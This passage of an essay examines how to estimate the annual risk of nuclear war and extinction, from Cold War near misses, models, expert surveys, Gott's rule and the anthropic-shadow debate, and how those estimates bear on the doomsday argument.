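Nuclear war was impossible before 1945 because nobody had the weapons. The United States was the only country with them until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Other pairs of nuclear-armed rivals came later. India and Pakistan, for instance, could not have fought a nuclear war with each other in 1962. The hazard rate for the world is therefore a sum of several rates that began at different times.

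Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* describes two of the incidents from the years before the Cuban crisis. In 1960, American early-warning systems reported with "99.9% certainty" that Soviet missiles were coming, but they had detected the rising moon. In 1961, a bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and a declassified report later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. Baum and colleagues count an event as a nuclear war only if one state attacks another with nuclear weapons, so an explosion at Goldsboro would have been an accident. It could still have led to a war if the Americans had mistaken it for an attack.

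The Cuban missile crisis is the most dangerous episode on record. Hellman thinks that its worst month probably held more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years from 1955, though it was only 0.13% of that time. The hazard rate that month would have been about 80 times the average. But the people involved disagreed widely about the danger. Kennedy, according to his speechwriter, put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in a hundred.

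The choice between these figures affects the whole history of the hazard rate. Hellman's own estimate of the risk is about 1% a year, which adds up to a total hazard of 0.66 over 66 years. One chance in three corresponds to a hazard of 0.41, so Kennedy's lower figure would put more than half of the total into a few weeks. His higher figure would exceed all of it. Bundy's figure would make the crisis about as dangerous as one average year. (Kennedy's odds were for war, which might not have become nuclear, so the two men may have disagreed less than it seems.)

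The crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 give some support to Garisto's view that the danger was greatest when nuclear weapons were new, but they came sixteen and seventeen years after the first bombs, when the arsenals were much larger. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, more than twice the number in 1962. The number of warheads is therefore a poor guide to the yearly chance of war, though it greatly affects how many people a war would kill.

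After the Cold War, Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than they deployed new ones. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that nine countries had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, roughly a sixth of the peak. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again in the coming years after its long decline. Military stockpiles are already growing, and Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that they held about 130 more warheads than a year earlier. China has around 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country.

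New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. This left the two largest arsenals uncapped for the first time in more than half a century, according to Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). The treaty still had no successor on 30 November, according to nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026), a copy of a United Nations report. On 19 November, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia had met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

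Several conflicts now involve nuclear-armed states. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists Russia's war in Ukraine, the rival American and Iranian blockades around the Strait of Hormuz, and the threat of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) describes the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 as the first large-scale aerial combat, missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states. SIPRI reports that India attacked bases that probably have nuclear roles, though both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

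This kind of information is hard to turn into a hazard rate. Bunn cites a 2022 estimate by American agencies of a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons *if* Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. To get the overall risk of nuclear use, one would also have to know how likely Ukraine was to threaten Crimea, and add the risk from every other way a war could have become nuclear.

### Estimates from models and history

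The simplest way to estimate the annual risk is to count past nuclear wars. By 2018 there had been one in 72 years of nuclear weapons, which suggests a rate of about 1.4% a year. Baum and colleagues reject this figure. The Second World War began before anyone had nuclear weapons and ended with only one country having them, so it is a poor model for later wars. The risk in a given year also depends on that year's politics, and the count leaves out near misses. They add that a large enough war would have left few people to make the estimate, which raises the question of what our survival shows about the risk.

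*What Are the Odds (2013)* applies Bayesian statistics to the historical record instead, on the grounds that classical methods are "woefully inadequate" with so little data. Others break the path to war into steps, because the early steps have happened and one can count them. Hellman did this in 2008 for a crisis like the one over Cuba. As Baum and colleagues summarise his model, he multiplied four numbers:

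- 0.06 a year for an event that could start such a crisis
- 0.33 for the chance that the event becomes a full crisis
- 0.1 to 0.5 for the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon
- 0.1 to 0.5 for the chance that this use leads to full-scale war

The product lies between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The first two numbers are based on very little history. Hellman counted three starting events: the Cuban crisis, President Reagan's threat of a new blockade of Cuba, and NATO's missile defence plans in eastern Europe. Baum and colleagues point out that with slightly different luck there could have been one such event or five. The last two numbers are not based on any historical record.

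In the more recent *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman estimates the annual risk only to an order of magnitude. He thinks that 10% is too high, since there has been no nuclear war in 66 years of deterrence. He also thinks that 0.1% is too low, since it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before the probability of destroying civilisation became significant. At a rate of one major crisis every 66 years, there would be about fifteen in that time, and he doubts that the world could get through them all. This leaves 1%, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%, though his argument is better at excluding the extremes than at supporting 1%. At those rates, a child born today would have between a 25% and a 92% chance of seeing a nuclear war within 85 years.

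Hellman believes the real rate has varied enormously, but he uses a constant one because nobody knows when the next period of high risk will come. This is sensible for long-range planning, but it makes his 1% an average over calm years and crises. That average would have been far too low for October 1962 and is probably too high for most quiet months.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a different danger, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for a real attack and launches a nuclear strike in response. It uses a *fault tree*, a diagram of the sequences of events that could lead to the same disaster. An alarm reaches the president only if officers pass it on at each of a series of military conferences, and the model assigns a probability to each stage. The model treats crises separately from calm periods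 because officers are more likely to believe an alarm during a crisis. The median estimate of the risk is about 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%.

Baum and colleagues later built a wider model with 14 scenarios, covering both deliberate and mistaken first strikes, and collected 60 historical incidents to go with it. They declined to calculate a probability because they would have had to judge how close each incident came to nuclear war, and historians disagree about whether many came close or none did.

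### Estimates from surveys

Researchers have also asked experts to estimate the risk, sometimes alongside *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such study, run for the Forecasting Research Institute, and reviews earlier ones. The table gives the median forecasts. The last column spreads each one evenly over its period, assuming a constant hazard rate.

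| Year and group | Event | Forecast | Rate per year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005, 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2015, 50 security experts | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 5% in 25 years, or 6.8% by 2030 | 0.2% or 0.45% |
| 2022, 12 experts | Nuclear weapons reduce the population by at least 10% by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
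| 2022, superforecasters | Same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024, 110 experts | At least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024, 41 superforecasters | Same | 1% | 0.05% |

Williams and colleagues give two versions of the 2015 result, so the table includes both. The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters tried to change each other's minds about threats to humanity.

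The 2005 and 2022 figures in the last column are not directly comparable, because the 2005 question was about any nuclear attack, the 2022 question was about the death of some 800 million people, and the respondents were different. The 95% drop between them therefore doesn't show that the danger fell by that much. Even the estimates from the two groups of superforecasters are hard to reconcile. For the period to 2050, those in 2022 gave a rate of 0.063% a year for the loss of a tenth of humanity. Two years later, another sample gave a slightly lower rate for a disaster that killed at least 10 million people, although any disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would also meet that threshold. The earlier forecasters may have been reacting to Russia's invasion of Ukraine a few months before, or the difference may be due to the samples and the wording.

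The 2022 forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply nearly the same yearly rate, about 0.11% for experts and between 0.05% and 0.06% for superforecasters. At least at the median, both groups expected the danger to stay about the same for 78 years, although it has never done so for nearly that long.

The 2024 study is more useful for seeing how an estimate should change with events. The median participant expected the risk of a nuclear catastrophe to triple if fighting broke out between Russia and NATO. The median expert expected a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to roughly double the risk and Iranian nuclear weapons to raise it by half. The experts gave each of these last two events a 25% chance by 2030. Neither an accidental detonation, like the one that nearly happened at Goldsboro, nor summits between hostile countries changed the median forecast. The result for summits suggests that the Shenzhen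 declaration would not have made much difference either. The median expert also thought that six policies together, including a crisis communications network and reviews of safeguards against accidental use, would halve the risk.

An estimate for a fixed end date also changes as time passes. If the experts' rate of 0.25% a year were correct and constant, their 5% chance of catastrophe before 2045 would fall to about 2.5% by 2035. It would fall because fewer years were left before 2045, even though the world would be no safer than in 2024.

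More recent forecasts cover shorter periods and divide escalation into stages. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks (2025)*, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, distinguishes between conventional war between nuclear-armed states, limited nuclear use, and all-out war. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* describes forecasts that a group called Swift produced within 12 hours during the India–Pakistan and Israel–Iran crises. Such forecasts help a government decide what to do that week, but they go out of date almost at once.

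### From nuclear war to extinction

The doomsday argument requires a probability that humanity ends, but most of the figures above are for much less severe events. A single nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people without starting a large war. According to some studies that Hellman cites, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which together have about 300 weapons, could kill up to a billion people, mainly because smoke would block sunlight and crops would fail. Even such a war would leave more than seven billion people alive.

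The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of nuclear weapons causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, and superforecasters put it at 0.074%. Dividing these medians by each group's median forecast for the loss of a tenth of the population suggests that experts expected about 7% of such disasters to end in extinction and superforecasters about 2%, though this is only a rough guide to what any individual believed. Other published estimates for roughly a century are similar. In Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 survey of researchers at a conference on catastrophic risk, the median estimate for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 1%. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk over the next hundred years at one in a thousand, including the risk of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

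The main reason to expect survivors is that a nuclear war would not reach everywhere. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that their worst case, a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, would kill more than five billion people through famine. That is most of humanity, but some countries in the southern hemisphere could still grow food. Climate scientists also disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years. However, the survivors might be too few or too poor to withstand a later disaster, and a future war could involve larger arsenals than today's.

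A permanent collapse could matter to the doomsday argument almost as much as extinction, because the argument counts births. Suppose a war left 10 million people, with 350,000 births a year, and the population never recovered. It would take more than 200,000 years for the total number of humans ever born to reach Bostrom's smaller figure of 200 billion.

The chance $q(s)$ that a nuclear war at time $s$ ends in extinction also depends on the year, and the hazard rate for extinction through nuclear war is $h(s)\,q(s)$. In 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful, so $q$ was close to zero however tense relations were. $q$ was probably highest in the 1980s, when there were the most warheads. The risk of extinction may therefore not have peaked in the same year as the risk of nuclear war.

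Confusing the risk of extinction with the risk of losing a tenth of humanity would have a large effect on the doomsday argument. If the evidence of birth rank multiplies the odds of an early end by a thousand, as in Bostrom's example, the experts' 0.55% risk of extinction becomes 85% and the superforecasters' 0.074% becomes 43%. Someone who mistakenly used the experts' 8% risk of losing a tenth of humanity would get 99%.

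### Asteroids, pandemics and AI

Some natural dangers hardly change from century to century. Hellman puts the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact at around one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century. The chance was practically the same in 1900. Estimates can still change with new evidence, for instance when astronomers find an asteroid or show that a known one will miss. But someone who didn't know the date could use the long-run rate without going far wrong, so the separation assumption works quite well for asteroid impacts.

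As with nuclear war, the assumption fails for engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence because nobody could have engineered a virus in 1900 or built a dangerous AI system in 1950. Ord estimated a one in thirty chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century and a one in ten chance from AI, compared with about one in ten thousand from all natural risks together. Most of the risk in his estimate therefore comes from technologies that did not exist for nearly all of human history.

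The 2022 tournament had similar results. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Nuclear war accounts for less than a tenth of either figure. In 1996, by contrast, Leslie discussed nuclear war before the other dangers.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* records that participants stopped updating these forecasts on 31 October 2022, which was a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked the questions that have known answers, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by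 2025, which one did. Anyone who uses the 6% or the 1% as a prior in 2026 is therefore using a 2022 estimate made by people who expected AI to develop more slowly than it has, though faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is more likely to cause extinction.

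## Total lifetime and remaining lifetime

A forecast of extinction by 2100 concerns only the years still to come, because the forecaster takes humanity's survival until now for granted. The doomsday argument requires a probability for humanity's total lifetime, $T$. If humanity's present age is $t$, the time remaining is $T-t$. Counted in births, the total is $N$, the number so far is $r$, and the number to come is $N-r$. Anyone who knows $t$ can turn an estimate of the time remaining into an estimate of the total by adding $t$. But the prior in the doomsday argument is supposed to belong to someone who doesn't know $t$.

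### Leslie's 1% risk

In *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2009), Ronald Pisaturo argues that the doomsday argument's key error is confusing future lifetime with total lifetime. He gives the details in *The Doomsday Argument and Self-Sampling Assumption are wrong* (2011). In a 1996 book, Leslie states Bayes' theorem in terms of how many humans will ever live, but then fills in probabilities for how much longer births will continue, either 150 years or many thousands of centuries. Pisaturo reckons that 150 years would add about 20 billion births to the 60 billion so far. Leslie is therefore treating the chance of extinction within 150 years as the chance that the total will be 80 billion. Pisaturo calls this "absurd" for someone who doesn't know their birth rank.

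The mistake would matter a great deal in Leslie's example. If the early total is 80 billion, a 1% risk of early doom rises to 50% when the alternative is 8 trillion and to 99% when it is 800 trillion. But if the 1% comes from someone who already knows the date, it should be treated as the posterior. The prior would then have to be about 0.01% in the first case and one in a million in the second.

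The philosopher Dennis Dieks made a similar reply, calling the doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective". Bostrom, in his notes to the *Preprint archive*, agrees that one can adjust the priors until the posterior is normal, but he thinks that anyone who does so has in effect accepted SIA. The calculation supports his view, since lowering the prior from 1% to 0.01% divides the odds of the smaller total by a hundred, and the larger total contains a hundred times as many people.

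An estimate of future danger, such as the risk of nuclear war, doesn't determine a species' total lifetime. Suppose that any species has a 5% chance of dying out in the first century after it builds nuclear weapons, and that 13 billion of its members are born in that century, which is about the present human birth rate.

| Births before the first nuclear century | Total births if the species dies out in that century |
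|---:|---:|
| 20 billion | 20 to 33 billion |
| 108 billion | 108 to 121 billion |
| 190 billion | 190 to 203 billion |
| 500 billion | 500 to 513 billion |

The danger is 5% in every row, but extinction would leave a total near 200 billion births only if about 190 billion people had been born when the century began. Someone who thought the four rows equally likely would put the probability of extinction in that century with such a total at 1.25%. About 108 billion humans had been born by 1950. At the present birth rate, the total will not reach 200 billion until about 2650, so Bostrom's 5% for that total can't be the risk in our first nuclear century.

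Leslie's personal estimate was also about the future, covering the next five centuries. Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, cites the book's risk figure of 30% and reports that Leslie privately explained that his estimate before applying the doomsday argument was 5%. The next five centuries begin at a different birth rank for each generation that considers them.

Greenberg draws out a consequence of this in the London Review of Books' *Apocalypse not just now*. If drawing one ball can be evidence for a small urn, drawing some other ball must be able to count against it. Ball number 50 would rule out an urn of ten. But people who make the doomsday argument restate "soon" and "delayed" from wherever they stand, so nobody can ever discover that they were born too late for doom to come soon. With a fixed total of 80 billion, the problem disappears, since anyone born 90 billionth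 would know that the hypothesis was false. (On the newer count of 117 billion births, it already is.)

### The date as evidence about causes

A defender of the doomsday argument can say that a nuclear analyst's ordinary estimate uses the date only as evidence about causes, such as which weapons exist and who controls them. The doomsday argument instead treats the birth rank as a draw from everyone who will ever live, and it is legitimate to use the same fact in both ways. One can set the rank aside and add it afterwards, as Bostrom did with the number on Mr Simpson's ball.

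This is a good answer to the charge of confusing two lifetimes. A reader of a history that ends in 1996 who doesn't know when they live still knows that, on Leslie's count, about 60 billion births preceded that year, and knows what dangers its weapons posed. They can add another 20 billion births to get a total of 80 billion without knowing their own birth rank. Pisaturo's objection therefore works only against someone who has forgotten human history itself, not just their place in it. It remains open whether this reader should also put the risk at 1%, since the people who arrived at that figure knew the date.

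Pisaturo has a second objection, which concerns estimates that describe the danger relative to the present. Leslie assumed that the risk per birth would drop sharply in about 150 years, when people began to spread through the galaxy. Pisaturo illustrates the difficulty with a species whose only danger is an asteroid. Suppose that the present lies somewhere in a period of $N$ years without an impact. If the yearly risk is always $q$, the present is equally likely to be any year $Y$ of the period, as SSA requires. But if the species has just built an asteroid destroyer that lowers the risk to $r$, then

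$$P(Y)\propto(1-q)^Y(1-r)^{N-Y}.$$

Early years are now more probable. If the annual risk is 1% before the destroyer and 0.01% after it, and the period lasts a thousand years, the hundredth year is about 2,900 times as probable as the nine-hundredth. Pisaturo concludes that a falling risk contradicts SSA.

A commenter called Manfred objected that when Pisaturo varies $Y$, he moves the destroyer's construction along with the present. Manfred wanted the present to move while the construction stayed fixed. Pisaturo answered that he held the present fixed, and that the unknown was how long ago the last impact had happened.

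Manfred's objection shows that "contradicts" is too strong. If the history is fixed and the risk falls at the 80 billionth birth, there is still exactly one person at every rank, and SSA can treat all ranks as equally likely. Pisaturo is right about the narrower point that placing the risk 150 years *from now* makes a claim about one's own position, so an estimate based on it depends on the date. The same is true of "we have nuclear weapons", unless one rewrites it as a statement about particular people at particular ranks.

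### Gott's rule

Pisaturo makes an exception for one calculation by Gott, which did start with probabilities for the total lifetime. Gott supposed that if there is nothing special about the moment at which we observe something, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in its lifetime. The fraction $t/T$ is then a random number between 0 and 1, and the chance that it is smaller than $1/K$ is $1/K$. For any $K$ greater than 1,

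$$P(T>Kt)=\frac1K.$$

So there is a 50% chance that something will last at least as long again as it already has, and a 95% chance that its remaining lifetime is between $1/39$ and 39 times its current age. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was 8 years old. It came down twenty years later, within the 95% range of about ten weeks to 312 years.

For a species 200,000 years old, the same range runs from about 5,100 years to 7.8 million. One can also count births instead of years. With 117 billion births so far, Scientific American gives a 50% chance that the eventual total will be between 156 and 468 billion. The choice matters most for the near future. The rule puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 0.05% if one counts years, but at 10% if one counts births at the present rate. Neither calculation uses information about nuclear weapons.

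This bothered the physicist Carlton Caves most. He accused Gott of replacing scientific enquiry with "a single, universal statistical rule". Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, think this accusation is unfair. Gott accepted that if you know the decay rate of a radioactive particle, its age is irrelevant to how much longer it will last. He also said that data on how long other intelligent species survive would be better than his prediction for ours.

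Bostrom thinks the concession defeats the prediction about humanity. He imagines belonging to a group that will blow up Stonehenge tonight, with the explosives already in the truck. The monument's age would be a poor guide to its future. If Gott's rule applies only to people who lack other relevant information, it can't apply to the human species, about which we know a great deal. Our knowledge of nuclear weapons is less conclusive than knowing that the explosives are in the truck, but it is clearly relevant.

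Monton and Kierland still defend a weaker claim, that in many cases a greater age is evidence of a longer future. They describe a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that started ten minutes ago and another that started years ago. It would be surprising to see the second one stop just then. But they also give cases where the rule fails. A couple who married a minute ago don't have an even chance of separating within the next minute, because we know something about marriages. For adults, greater age means less time left. The prior determines whether greater age is evidence of a longer future, a shorter one or neither.

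Caves and Olum instead object that a process you come across at a random moment is more likely to be a long-lasting one, just as you are more likely to walk in on a long film than a short one. This multiplies the prior for each lifetime $T$ by $T$, which cancels the factor of $1/T$ for finding the process at a particular age. You learn only that the lifetime is at least $t$. Monton and Kierland reply that Gott's prior may already be about processes that exist now, and that processes may not be spread evenly through time.

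Bostrom adds that Gott's method is legitimate only if the period in which you could have made your observation matches the lifetime of the thing observed. That is doubtful for the Berlin Wall, since Gott was alive before it was built. Garisto points out that this condition isn't a problem for the world we were born into, since we can't observe it from before its beginning or after its end. When the method is applied to humanity, the choice of prior is a more serious problem.

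### How much of the result comes from the prior

In his original paper of 1993, Gott did not mention a prior. The following year he supplied one, in which the probability of a total lifetime is proportional to $1/T$. The chance of observing a particular age, given the lifetime, is also proportional to $1/T$. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives a posterior of $t/T^2$ for lifetimes longer than $t$, and so

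$$P(T>Kt\mid t)=\int_{Kt}^{\infty}\frac{t}{T^2}\,dT=\frac1K.$$

The usual justification for the $1/T$ prior, from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, is that it is the only prior that gives numerically the same predictions whether one measures in minutes or years, and whether one arrives on a Monday or a Tuesday. This is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about geysers, but not for nuclear war, because a prediction made in 1850 should differ from one made in 1950.

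Garisto compares this prior with two others, a constant one and one proportional to $1/T^2$. He also separates two ways of using the age. If the world has one true lifetime, the age multiplies the prior by $1/T$. If worlds with all the candidate lifetimes exist, the age only rules out lifetimes shorter than $t$, as in the argument of Caves and Olum. (Which of these is right depends on how one thinks the observer is selected.) Suppose that a civilisation is 10,000 years old and can't last more than a million. Garisto's formulas give these chances of its reaching 100,000 years:

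| Prior for the total lifetime | Age used only as a lower limit | Age also multiplies the prior by $1/T$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Constant | 91% | 50% |
| Proportional to $1/T$ | 50% | 9% |
| Proportional to $1/T^2$ | 9% | 1% |

Gott's rule would give 10%, and the table has 9% only because of the upper limit of a million years. The 9% figure appears twice in the table. Caves, like Gott, derived the rule from the $1/T$ prior, while Garisto holds that $1/T^2$ is the right prior for the observer Gott describes, who simply finds himself in a world. If Garisto is right, our position in time contributes only the lower limit.

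He shows this by leaving out the age. Let $T_-$ be the shortest lifetime that one considers possible. With a $1/T^2$ prior and no upper limit, the chance that a world will last more than $K$ times this minimum is $1/K$ before one takes its age into account, so the pessimism is already in the prior.

Suppose someone set the minimum lifetime, $T_-$, at 1,000 years and then learned that their civilisation was 10,000 years old. With the $1/T^2$ prior, its chance of reaching 100,000 years would rise from 1% to 10%, because it had already survived the period in which most civilisations fail. If they had set the minimum above the present age, $t$, they would have been certain that the world could not end tomorrow. Garisto considers it most reasonable to set $T_-$ equal to $t$, since we know that our world has lasted this long and can't know that it will last any longer. Learning the age then changes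 nothing in the middle column. But the supposed prior for the total lifetime then already contains the date, which was Pisaturo's complaint about Leslie's prior.

Gott's rule also implies a hazard rate. If the chance of surviving from age $t$ to age $T$ is $t/T$, the hazard rate at age $T$ is $1/T$, so the yearly risk halves whenever the age doubles. A species 200,000 years old would face a 0.0005% risk of extinction a year from all causes. The experts in the 2022 tournament estimated the risk from nuclear weapons alone at about 0.007% a year, fourteen times as much. Applied to births instead of years, Gott's rule gives a present risk of 0.11% a year, far above the experts' figure. In both versions, the risk per year or per birth falls steadily as humanity ages, whereas the danger from nuclear weapons appeared suddenly in the 1940s.

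### Constant and changing hazard rates

There is one case in which the date has no effect on an estimate of the time remaining. If the hazard rate is a known constant $\lambda$, the chance of surviving another $s$ years is $e^{-\lambda s}$ at any age, and the expected time remaining is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\,ds=\frac1\lambda.$$

A civilisation with a 0.01% risk of extinction each year can expect to last another 10,000 years, whatever its age. Its expected *total* lifetime is 11,000 years if it is already 1,000 years old and 110,000 years if it is already 100,000 years old.

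The doomsday argument gives different answers for the three civilisations, even though all three are assumed to face the same danger every year. If the population is constant and there is a single true lifetime, the argument multiplies the prior for each total lifetime $T$ by $1/T$. The expected time remaining is then about 4,000 years for the civilisation that is 1,000 years old, 6,800 years for the one that is 10,000 years old, and 9,200 years for the one that is 100,000 years old. Thomas's rule about known chances gives 10,000 years in all three cases. This is the same disagreement as over Northcott's asteroid.

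The age is irrelevant only if the rate is both constant and known, since a long survival is some evidence that an unknown rate is low. If the rate changes, the expected time remaining changes too. In the earlier example, the hazard rate of nuclear war was zero before 1945, 2% a year until 1962 and 0.5% a year afterwards. Someone who knew these rates would have expected to wait 202 years for a nuclear war in 1900, 157 years in 1945 and 200 years in late 1962. The expected wait would still be 200 years in 2026 if the rate stayed at 0.5%.

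## What survival since 1945 shows about the risk

Nobody knows the true hazard rates, so anyone estimating them has to rely on experience. The main evidence so far is that no state has attacked another with nuclear weapons since August 1945.

Someone who fell into a coma late in 1945, expecting nuclear weapons to wipe out humanity within ten years, should become less pessimistic on waking up in 2026. Their birth rank is the same as before, so it gives them no new reason to expect an early end. But they now know that humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons. They can infer this from the date alone, because nobody would be alive in 2026 if everyone had died in 1983. They could also learn from a history book that there has been no nuclear war in that time.

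A person who had no idea of the date and then learned it would learn both their birth rank and how long humanity had survived. Under SSA, an early rank makes a small total number of humans, $N$, more probable. Long survival makes a high hazard rate less probable, and so makes a larger total more probable. The usual calculation updates only on the rank, which has a likelihood of $1/N$, and relies on the prior to account for survival.

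Some writers object that survival isn't evidence of anything, because nobody could have observed the alternative.

### The anthropic shadow

Max Tegmark and Bostrom raised this objection in 2005, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* They argued that observers always find themselves on a planet that has escaped so far, however common cosmic catastrophes are, so the nearly 4 billion years that life on Earth has lasted do not show that such catastrophes are very rare. In their view, our survival does not even rule out that they sterilise a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of Earth's formation to limit the rate. If the catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed about 9 billion years after the big bang. This suggests a rate of at most about one per billion years.

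The astronomer Milan Ćirković published a simple model of the effect in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed it further. In their model, a catastrophe has a probability $P$ of happening in some past period, and humanity has a probability $Q$ of surviving it. If $E$ is the fact that we exist now, Bayes' theorem gives

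$$P(\text{catastrophe}\mid E)=\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

Their example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra, which may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people 74,000 years ago. Suppose that such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Of a thousand planets like ours, 500 would have no eruption and 50 would have one and survive it. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still had people, or 9%, would have an eruption in their history. The true probability of an eruption is 5.5 times as high.

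This ratio grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They call the histories that nobody could have lived to observe the *anthropic shadow*. We could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, so the absence of such a crater does not show that these asteroids are harmless or rare. Evidence from elsewhere can help, since astronomers can safely observe supernovae in other galaxies.

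Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on natural dangers. They list nuclear war among the existential risks but say that we can generally learn little about human-made dangers from the distant past.

### The Cold War version

Other people have applied the same reasoning to the Cold War. *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold*, a blog post from 2014, describes an online discussion of why there had been no nuclear war. The most popular answer was that people are more likely to find themselves in a world without one. On this view, the Cold War could have been extremely dangerous, and survivors would still see no nuclear war in their past.

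The post objects that this kind of answer could explain anything. King George VI had five siblings, and you, as someone who now knows this, could not exist in a world where he had six. Yet nobody would say that your existence explains the size of his family. Someone who asks why there was no war wants to know whether the world was lucky or deterrence worked better than expected, and the fact that they are alive does not help them decide.

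Several readers replied that a nuclear war would greatly reduce the number of people able to ask about it, whereas another royal baby would not. This distinction is fair, but they still need to show that the number of people who could have asked affects what those who do ask should believe.

### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it does not. He imagines a series of generations on Earth. Before each one there is a probability $P$ that a supervolcano erupts, and life survives each eruption with probability $Q$. Jack belongs to the $n$th generation and knows $Q$ but not $P$. He finds traces of eruptions before a fraction $f$ of the generations so far. If $n$ is large, Thomas says, Jack should conclude that $P$ is close to $f$. The argument goes through three easier cases before it reaches Jack's:

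1. Jacob tosses a coin many times, and a fraction $f$ of the tosses are heads. He should conclude that the probability of heads is close to $f$.
2. Jacob has a dog that barks at each head with probability $1-Q$, but it happens to stay silent throughout. If there were $k$ heads, the probability of silence was $Q^k$, however biased the coin. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the silence tells him nothing more about the bias.
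3. Jill lives on Mars and studies the Earth. An eruption is like a head, and a fatal eruption is like a bark. There have been no fatal eruptions, and Jill should conclude that $P$ is close to $f$. Her own life never depended on the result.
4. Jack knows everything about the Earth that Jill knows, including that its $n$th generation exists. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. This has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should agree with her.

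The calculation by Ćirković and colleagues is correct for someone who already knows $P$. If $P$ is one half and $Q$ is 0.1, survivors should expect to find eruptions in about one period out of eleven. This does not mean that survivors who find one eruption in eleven periods should conclude that $P$ is one half, because they also have to consider how unlikely they would have been to survive if it were.

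Suppose Jack finds one eruption in eleven periods and is choosing between $P=1/2$ and $P=1/11$. If he takes his survival for granted, the record favours $1/2$ by about 4 to 1. But life had only a 0.14% chance of lasting eleven periods if $P=1/2$, compared with 39% if $P=1/11$, so his survival favours $1/11$ by about 280 to 1. Taken together, the record and his survival favour $1/11$ by about 72 to 1, exactly as one head in eleven tosses would if $P$ were a coin's chance of landing heads. Thomas calls the mistake of leaving out survival a form of *base-rate neglect*, or ignoring how probable something was before the latest evidence.

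The same point applies to a standard illustration of selection effects, in which Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only large fish, and she can't infer from this how many small ones are in the pond. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that there are no small fish. In Jack's case, the existence of an $n$th generation is evidence of the same kind.

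Thomas expects the step from the dog to Mars to be one of the controversial points. Eruptions, unlike barking, affect how many people will ever live, so someone who had no idea who they were might treat the chance of an eruption differently from the chance of heads. Thomas relies here on his rule about known chances. A person who rejects that rule may get a doomsday shift, but the shift comes from the size of the whole population and would affect Jill as much as Jack.

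### High and low nuclear risk

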